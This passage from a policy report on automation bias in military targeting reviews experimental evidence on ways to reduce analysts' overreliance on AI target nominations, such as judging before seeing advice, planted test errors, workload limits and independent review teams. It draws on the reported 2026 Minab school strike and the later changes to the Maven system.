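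### No trial against a wrong machine recommendation

None of these trials gave analysts a recommendation from a machine, and no published trial appears to have tested whether a structured technique helps people reject a wrong one. The results on confirmation bias are a poor substitute, partly because the British trial could not show whether ACH helps analysts who trust a source too much. In its scenario, the captured man had taken a truth serum, and the instructions told analysts to treat his information as accurate.

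Two later experiments did vary the quality of the evidence. In 2020 Karvetski and Mandel gave people information from sources of differing reliability, and those who used ACH gave no more coherent probabilities than those who did not. Researchers in the Netherlands gave 62 military analysts and officer cadets two problems that differed in how credible the evidence was. About five in six changed their answer accordingly. Among those who weighed evidence on both sides, 98 per cent made the change, but only three of the nine who relied on inconsistent evidence alone, as ACH instructs, did so.

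Nine people are too few to prove that ACH's rule makes analysts less alert to bad sources. The researchers also labelled the credibility of each item for the Dutch participants, an advantage that targeting analysts often lack. A machine nomination may come with no such label, or with a confidence score that is wrong.

The trials of ACH with analysts also gave participants all the evidence. At a workstation, the mistake often comes before the analyst weighs any evidence, when they do not open the newer image. ACH might help here, since its second step is to consider what evidence is missing. The closest support comes from the British trial, where more ACH users than non-users took account of all 12 facts, but those facts were already on the page.

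The wrong belief also has a different origin. In the *Iowa* experiment, people formed their own first impression from the early evidence and then favoured it, whereas an analyst given a machine nomination starts with the machine's conclusion. Training people to score each item more fairly would not stop them from treating the nomination as evidence that it is correct.

Everyday use of the techniques is no more informative. Artner and colleagues found structured techniques only in papers that dealt mainly with how events might develop. None of those papers used one to settle a factual question about the past or present, such as what a building is for.

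ACH might work better on machine nominations than on the problems used to test it. It reduced bias among people without experience, and armies bring inexperienced people into targeting when a war begins. To find out, researchers would need to give analysts a mix of right and wrong nominations, along with independent evidence that they would see only if they chose to open it, and record how often they accepted wrong nominations and rejected right ones. The comparison group should spend as long on each file without using a technique, because ACH might help only by slowing people down.

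## Which other measures reduce overreliance on machine advice?

If ACH helps only by slowing people down, a unit could get the same benefit with less effort, for example by making analysts wait before accepting a nomination. Researchers have tested this and several other measures against machine advice that was sometimes wrong. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 studies from the previous ten years and concluded that explaining a machine's output often fails to make decisions more accurate, and that getting people to verify the output themselves is more promising. Most trials used medical, aviation or laboratory tasks, so the results suggest which measures are worth trying in targeting but not how well each would work there.

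### Judging before seeing the advice

Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested whether people judge better if they commit to an answer before seeing the advice. In their first experiment, 150 Spanish adults each considered three criminal cases online, with seven witness statements per case that all pointed towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group of 76 people confirmed or changed the AI's rating before giving their own judgement, while the other 74 gave their judgement first.

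Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when people saw it before judging. The design partly explains this, since advice cannot affect a judgement made before it appears. The experiment therefore gives stronger evidence that a wrong label makes the judgement that follows less accurate, and weaker evidence that people will keep their first answer once they see the label. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested again. People were most accurate when they made an estimate, saw the algorithm's and then answered again. They were less accurate when they saw the algorithm's estimate first or never saw it.

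Official software often gives its advice before the user has made a judgement. Prison officials in Catalonia, for example, assess whether inmates will reoffend by confirming or changing a rating from a system called RisCanvi. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of the people it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. These figures do not prove automation bias, because the disagreement rate covers all inmates and the system may be much better at recognising low-risk ones. But the officials probably do not know the 18 per cent figure, and they never record an estimate of their own.

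Before seeing the software's label for a nominated building, the analyst would open the newest image and write down what the building appears to be. The time this adds depends mainly on how often the analyst and the software disagree. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 nominations, 50 are wrong. Analysts working without the label contradict 40 of those 50, but they also misread 190 of the 950 correct ones. If each first look takes two minutes and each of the 230 disagreements takes half an hour to resolve, the first looks take about 33 hours and the disagreements take 115.

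The software would be right in 190 of those 230 disagreements, or 83 per cent. Analysts may learn from this to side with the software whenever their own judgement differs, which would make the first look pointless. A unit could guard against this by requiring a specific piece of independent evidence to settle each disagreement. The first look also has to draw on a different source from the software's.

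### Forced pauses and questions

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person think. Medicine and aviation used such steps before AI, including checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such functions with AI advice. Their 199 online participants looked at meals and chose a replacement for the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it.

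These steps reduced overreliance significantly more than showing people an explanation with the suggestion, but they did not eliminate it. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so a command that chose its software by asking analysts which version they preferred could pick the one that reduces overreliance least. The steps helped people who enjoy effortful thinking the most, so the average benefit may not apply to every analyst.

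A unit could ask analysts a question that they can answer only from the evidence, such as "What is the date of the latest image, and what is at the main entrance?" A supervisor can later compare the answer with the image, whereas a ticked box marked "I have reviewed the evidence" gives the supervisor nothing to compare. The question would also be better than a 30-second pause on each nomination, because an analyst can wait 30 seconds without opening the latest image. The pause would add only a little over eight hours of work across the whole unit for every 1,000 nominations.

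Too many interruptions can increase mental load and worsen performance, according to the 2026 paper on execution plans. To limit interruptions, a unit could ask the question only where the file contains nothing recent from outside the original record. The same yes-or-no test could select sites for analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH).

### Explanations and confidence scores

Trials give little support for explanations as a remedy, even though a reason is easier to check than a bare label. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients with breathing failure. The clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time without help. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when they also saw which parts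 of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The difference between the two falls could be due to chance. The highlighted areas could have revealed that the model was relying on irrelevant features, but most clinicians evidently did not realise this.

Explanations can also increase misplaced trust. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. Romeo and Conti report that both very technical and very simple explanations can have this effect, especially on less experienced professionals who know little about AI. A meta-analysis cited in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

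Some explanations reduce overreliance. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies in which a total of 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. People relied on the AI too much when its answer was hard to check, and less when the explanation made checking much easier than solving the maze themselves. An explanation such as "The building matches known military sites" gives a targeting analyst nothing to check. A more useful one would be "The label comes from a record last changed eight years ago; a newer image is available here", because it identifies the weak point and links to independent evidence.

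Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found that showing people an AI's confidence scores helped them trust it more when it was more likely to be right, but did not by itself make their decisions more accurate. One reason is that, for decisions to improve, the person also has to know something the AI does not.

A confidence score is useful only if it is calibrated, so that about nine in ten nominations marked "90 per cent" are correct. Scores from the experimental Air Force system, which reported 90 per cent confidence but was right a quarter of the time, would have made overreliance worse. A unit could check calibration by sampling nominations at each score and using independent evidence to identify the sites. It would need to check each type of target separately.

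### Warnings about error

Vicente and Matute tested an easier measure, telling people that the machine makes mistakes. Participants sorted pictures of invented tissue samples as healthy or diseased, based on which of two colours was more common. They sorted 60 with an AI's help and then 25 without it. Whenever the AI was wrong, it made the same type of mistake.

| Experiment | Participants | Groups compared | Result |
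|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | Told the AI was "20% wrong", told it was "80% correct", or told nothing | Stressing the errors reduced reliance on wrong advice more than stressing accuracy |
| 2 | 198 | General warning about AI errors and biases, or no warning | The warning made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias |
| 3 | 243 | AI with a warning, AI without one, or a warning and no AI | The warning gave some protection, but people with AI still made more errors than people without it |

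The first result is easy to apply if the error rate is known. A screen that displays "about 1 in 5 of these labels is wrong" gives the same information as one that displays "80 per cent accurate", but probably prompts more checking. In two earlier experiments by Kim and Song, people also accepted an AI's advice less readily when they knew how well it performed, but the wording made no difference. The framing effect may therefore be small or limited to certain tasks.

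The third experiment suggests that a warning cannot make up for bad advice on a task that people already do well. Participants could tell the two colours apart without help, so the AI had little to offer them. Analysts, by contrast, need software to search thousands of images. But where they are better than the software at identifying what it finds, Vicente and Matute's result supports hiding the software's label until they have made their own identification.

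### Practice with machine errors

Training can expose people to a machine's mistakes before those mistakes matter. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people manage a simulated industrial process with software that diagnosed faults. Participants who had seen some of the software's rare failures in training checked its diagnoses more thoroughly than those who had only been told that failures were possible. The training reduced complacency but did not eliminate it.

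*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) reports that teaching some participants in a simulated flight task about automation bias reduced errors of commission (following wrong advice) but not errors of omission (missing problems the software didn't flag). In a targeting unit, similar training might lead analysts to question a doubtful label but not to look for a clinic the software hasn't flagged. The study is old and used simple automation, but it distinguishes between these two kinds of error, which many newer trials don't.

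Instructors should also be careful about when and how often they show analysts the AI failing. Studies cited by Vicente and Matute found that people who saw an AI fail early became less likely to follow it, but risked becoming too reluctant to use it at all. Analysts who are shown only failures will reject more nominations, right or wrong. A targeting course should therefore mix wrong nominations with right ones that look suspicious, and score analysts on how often they follow the AI when it is wrong and when it is right.

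Drivers learn to use driver-assistance software mainly from experience. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million vehicles and updated their software with more prominent alerts. According to a 2024 brief by Kahn and colleagues, the update came with a written summary that drivers could ignore, but no training or certification. American regulators opened a new investigation four months later. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that armed forces could do better than companies because they control how their users train and work. They would need to use that control each time the software changes, because an analyst certified on last year's version may not know which checks the new version performs.

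### Accountability for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to justify their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), using students on a flight task. Students who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. The kind of accountability mattered, since a person judged on speed has a reason to accept the machine's answer.

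However, holding professional airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance in a 1998 experiment by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Pilots who said they felt personally responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors, whether or not the experiment held them accountable. Feeling responsible may have made them more careful, or pilots who were already careful may have been more likely to feel responsible.

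Analysts can be held accountable for accuracy only if somebody measures it. A command that counts only completed files will in practice hold its analysts accountable for speed. The random audits that could reveal unnoticed errors would also let the command judge analysts on accuracy, provided the audits cover rejected nominations as well as approved ones. Otherwise analysts can protect themselves by rejecting every difficult case, and nobody will notice the good warnings and real targets among them.

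Disciplining people after a disaster is a poor way to reduce overreliance. It can come late, as when the CIA punished staff nearly a year after the Belgrade bombing, and it misses most careless checks because they do not lead to disaster.

### Planted test errors

A unit can also plant mistakes to measure how often its analysts catch them. Airport security services do this with software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. After the screener reports or misses the weapon, the system reveals that it was a test. Screeners get feedback and see threats more often.

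People miss more items in a visual search when those items are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. Planting errors among the nominations makes errors less rare for analysts. If 2 in every 100 nominations are wrong, adding 5 planted errors means that analysts meet 7 errors in 105 nominations, or one in 15. They also have about 5 per cent more nominations to review.

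Planted errors would also measure the share of wrong nominations that analysts catch, a figure missing from accounts of Gaza and Iran. A small test gives only a rough estimate. An analyst who accepts 8 of 40 planted errors has an acceptance rate of 20 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 36 per cent. Results for a whole unit would be more useful than rankings of individual analysts.

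The planted errors have to resemble real mistakes. A hospital with a red cross on its roof would be too easy to spot, but a former barracks with an old record and a recent school website would test whether analysts look for newer evidence. Some tests should also involve a missing alert, such as an unlisted clinic next to a genuine military site. A planted file could lead to a real attack, so the system would have to block its coordinates from every later step, even if the analyst approves it. Airport screening shows that this kind of testing is workable, but not that it would reduce deference to a machine's label.

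### What changed after Minab

The largest known attempt to fix a targeting system after a failure relies mainly on more software. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that the strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility, and the Pentagon has not released its report.

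According to Torpey, officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that American databases still listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users at Central Command had reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory records, although it is unclear why. If this account is correct, these users made an error of omission by treating the absence of an alert as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault and that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies".

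Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the platform, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also relays Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts decide whether a building is military or civilian. Staff have added more information from public sources to show civilian activity near a target. Central Command has also tightened how it reviews and updates planned targets before a strike. The benefit of this last change is unclear, because former officials had told Albergotti that reviewers already rechecked targets in the final 24 to 48 hours.

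### The case for machine checks

The Minab case is a strong argument for having software compare records with public information. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps, and commercial satellite images from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. A program could have looked up the address of every site on the list and sent an analyst any results that contradicted the records. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* (2026) reports that some targeting experts hope for this kind of automated comparison. The work is dull and repetitive, and people had been neglecting it since at least the 1990s.

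Public sources can also be wrong. An armed force could label a base as a school on an online map, and a real school in a poor district may be missing from the map. A contradiction between a public source and the AI system's nomination should therefore prompt a human review, but the lack of a contradiction should not count as confirmation.

One objection is that the new check may share the old system's sources. If Maven reassesses a target by rereading the database that produced it, the two will agree, just as the databases did before the Belgrade bombing. The added open-source intelligence reduces this risk, but nobody outside the programme knows how often the check uses it. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and an analyst removes the school from today's list, the database entry stays wrong for the next user until somebody changes it. The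 same problem arose at Minab, where an analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019 in a system that had no connection to the main targeting database, and the notes never reached the people who prepared the strike.

The other objection is that analysts may trust the check too much. Some users expected Maven to catch outdated records when it had no such function, and they now have a better reason to expect it. Whether that leaves them worse off depends on how good the check is. The table uses 1,000 invented nominations, 50 of which rest on outdated records. It assumes that analysts catch 40 per cent of those 50 without the check, and that they resolve every case it flags correctly.

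| Wrong nominations that remain | Check flags 60% of errors | Check flags 30% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| No machine check | 30 | 30 |
| Machine check, and analysts examine the rest as carefully as before | 12 | 21 |
| Machine check, and analysts examine only what it flags | 20 | 35 |

If analysts stop looking at unflagged files, a good check still helps, but a weak one does harm because it catches fewer errors than the analysts used to find themselves. The middle row also rests on the optimistic assumption that errors the software misses are no harder than average for people to spot.

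The only public evidence that the new functions are effective comes from a person familiar with the work, who told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is plausible, but we cannot place Maven in either column of the table without the number of anomalies, false alarms and misses. The Pentagon could run the new version on the records and images available before 28 February, with Minab and other converted sites mixed in with real bases, and publish how many it flags. Some defence officials and outside experts remain worried that outdated intelligence could cause another such strike.

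The check would also do less good if it replaced people. Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon cut its civilian-protection staff, scrapped a records database, and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work.

### Limits on nominations per analyst

In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), former officials said the software mostly worked as its designers intended, but the people behind it may be unable to keep up. One of them, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, said forces use these systems mainly to generate as many high-value targets as possible. Limiting the number of nominations per analyst would set the pace by how many analysts can check.

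Medicine offers a precedent for limiting workload and rechecking results. Under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, American laboratory staff who look for cancer cells may examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours. Laboratories must also recheck at least a tenth of the cervical smears that staff have marked as normal. The rules followed reports that overworked screeners had missed cancers. The slide limit reflects a link between speed and accuracy, and it does not depend on screeners to judge when they are working too fast.

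A targeting unit could calculate its daily limit on nominations from the time that a proper check takes. If a check needs 15 minutes, 20 analysts working eight hours can examine 640 nominations a day. Examining 1,000 would take 32 analysts one day, or 20 analysts about a day and a half. Some valid targets would have to wait, which could be serious if one of them is a missile launcher. A commander could be allowed to exceed the limit, provided the order and the reason for it are recorded.

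Limiting how many files each analyst handles will not help if policy allows a shallow check. In Gaza, the reported staffing allowed much longer checks than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described. The rule would also have to specify what the analyst must examine. No published trial appears to have tested such a limit in targeting.

### Expiry dates for records

A new expiry date for listed targets might overlap with American rules that already limit the age of the intelligence behind them, but the Minab case suggests a weakness in how staff renew entries. In a 2026 letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine's office wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target after an analyst had raised concerns in 2019. If that is right, staff kept reapproving the entry without anyone acting on new evidence.

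An expiry date would work better if it ran from the latest independent evidence instead of the latest signature. Renewing the entry would then require a new image or another fresh source. In Minab's case, any clear image taken after 2018 should have led analysts to question the entry.

The period should be shorter if buildings change use more often. If 3 per cent of listed sites change use each year, 97 per cent of records are still right after one year, 86 per cent after five and 78 per cent after eight. The 3 per cent is invented, but an agency could estimate the real figure from a sample of old entries.

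Renewing the records would take modest effort because analysts can do it before a war. Renewing 10,000 records every year at 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours, roughly the working year of two analysts. Even at two hours each, it would take about 12 analysts. But if a war begins when many entries have lapsed, commanders will be under pressure to renew them all at once, and a careless mass renewal could be no better than none. Software could prevent this by spreading the renewals over the year and starting with places that are easy to confuse.

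### A separate team with power to stop a strike

Adding a second person is not enough to reduce overreliance. Skitka and colleagues' 2000 study of automation bias training also compared pairs with people working alone. The pairs were just as likely as individuals to miss events that the software had failed to report and to follow its wrong instructions, so a second person watching the same display seems to miss what the first one misses.

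A separate team would need its own sources and would ideally identify the site before seeing the nomination. The Pentagon's civilian-harm programme, which planned to map where civilians were, was a step towards this before it lost most of its staff. According to Torpey, nobody on the programme's teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched. A reviewer with a recent map would have had a good chance of recognising a school, though no one can know whether a larger team would have reviewed the site in time.

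The team would also need a rule that delays a strike when someone doubts the target. In his letter, Senator Kaine asks what formal procedures analysts have for reporting such concerns and what review must follow. Both were missing in 1999, when an officer had to persuade colleagues by telephone. Under a workable rule, any documented doubt about a fixed building's use could hold the strike until someone answers it with independent evidence. For most buildings, a day's delay would do little harm. If the target is a launcher preparing to fire, the commander would need the power to overrule the hold, with that decision also recorded.

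Such a team could cause needless delay. If it holds 50 of 1,000 strikes and is right about 5, the command has to decide whether avoiding 5 wrongful attacks is worth 45 delays. For fixed sites it surely is. But the command can make that decision only if it counts the holds and their outcomes, and no force has published such figures.

In a Foreign Policy In Focus commentary, Brian Hudson objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after a strike causes grave civilian harm. Such a pause would come too late for the first victims, but it could prevent a repeat if the same database or software fault affects other targets on the list. After Minab, it would have meant rechecking every site with a record of similar age before attacking any more of them.

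Human intervention can sometimes make outcomes worse. Kahn points out that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to monitor a catapult launch but keep their hands off the stick, because the computer handles the launch more reliably and manual corrections make crashes more likely. Navy engineers could compare the computer with human pilots over many launches. Commanders have no comparable record for software that identifies converted buildings, which is a reason for people to keep the power to stop a strike until such a record exists.

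### What international texts ask of states

States have begun to name automation bias in international documents, though in general terms. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (2023) by October 2024, but it is not legally binding. As Kahn and colleagues quote it, states should train the people who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its capabilities and limits and "to mitigate the risk of automation bias". Training is the only remedy in this provision, and the older flight experiments suggest that training is less effective against errors of omission, the kind that officials describe at Minab.

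A provisional text of May 2025 from a United Nations expert group on lethal autonomous weapons would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". Detecting the bias would require some form of measurement, such as audits or planted errors, but the text does not set an acceptable error rate. The group's subject is weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action, so a government could argue that the text does not cover Maven because a commander approves each strike.

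The law of war already requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, whoever or whatever proposed it. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September 2026 that the United States had failed in this duty at Minab, and that the failure "went beyond mere negligence". The Pentagon declined to comment on the finding. The duty sets no minimum time or number of sources for a check, but what is feasible depends partly on the tools available. An armed force with software that can compare a target record with a public map in seconds will find it harder to argue that the comparison was not feasible.
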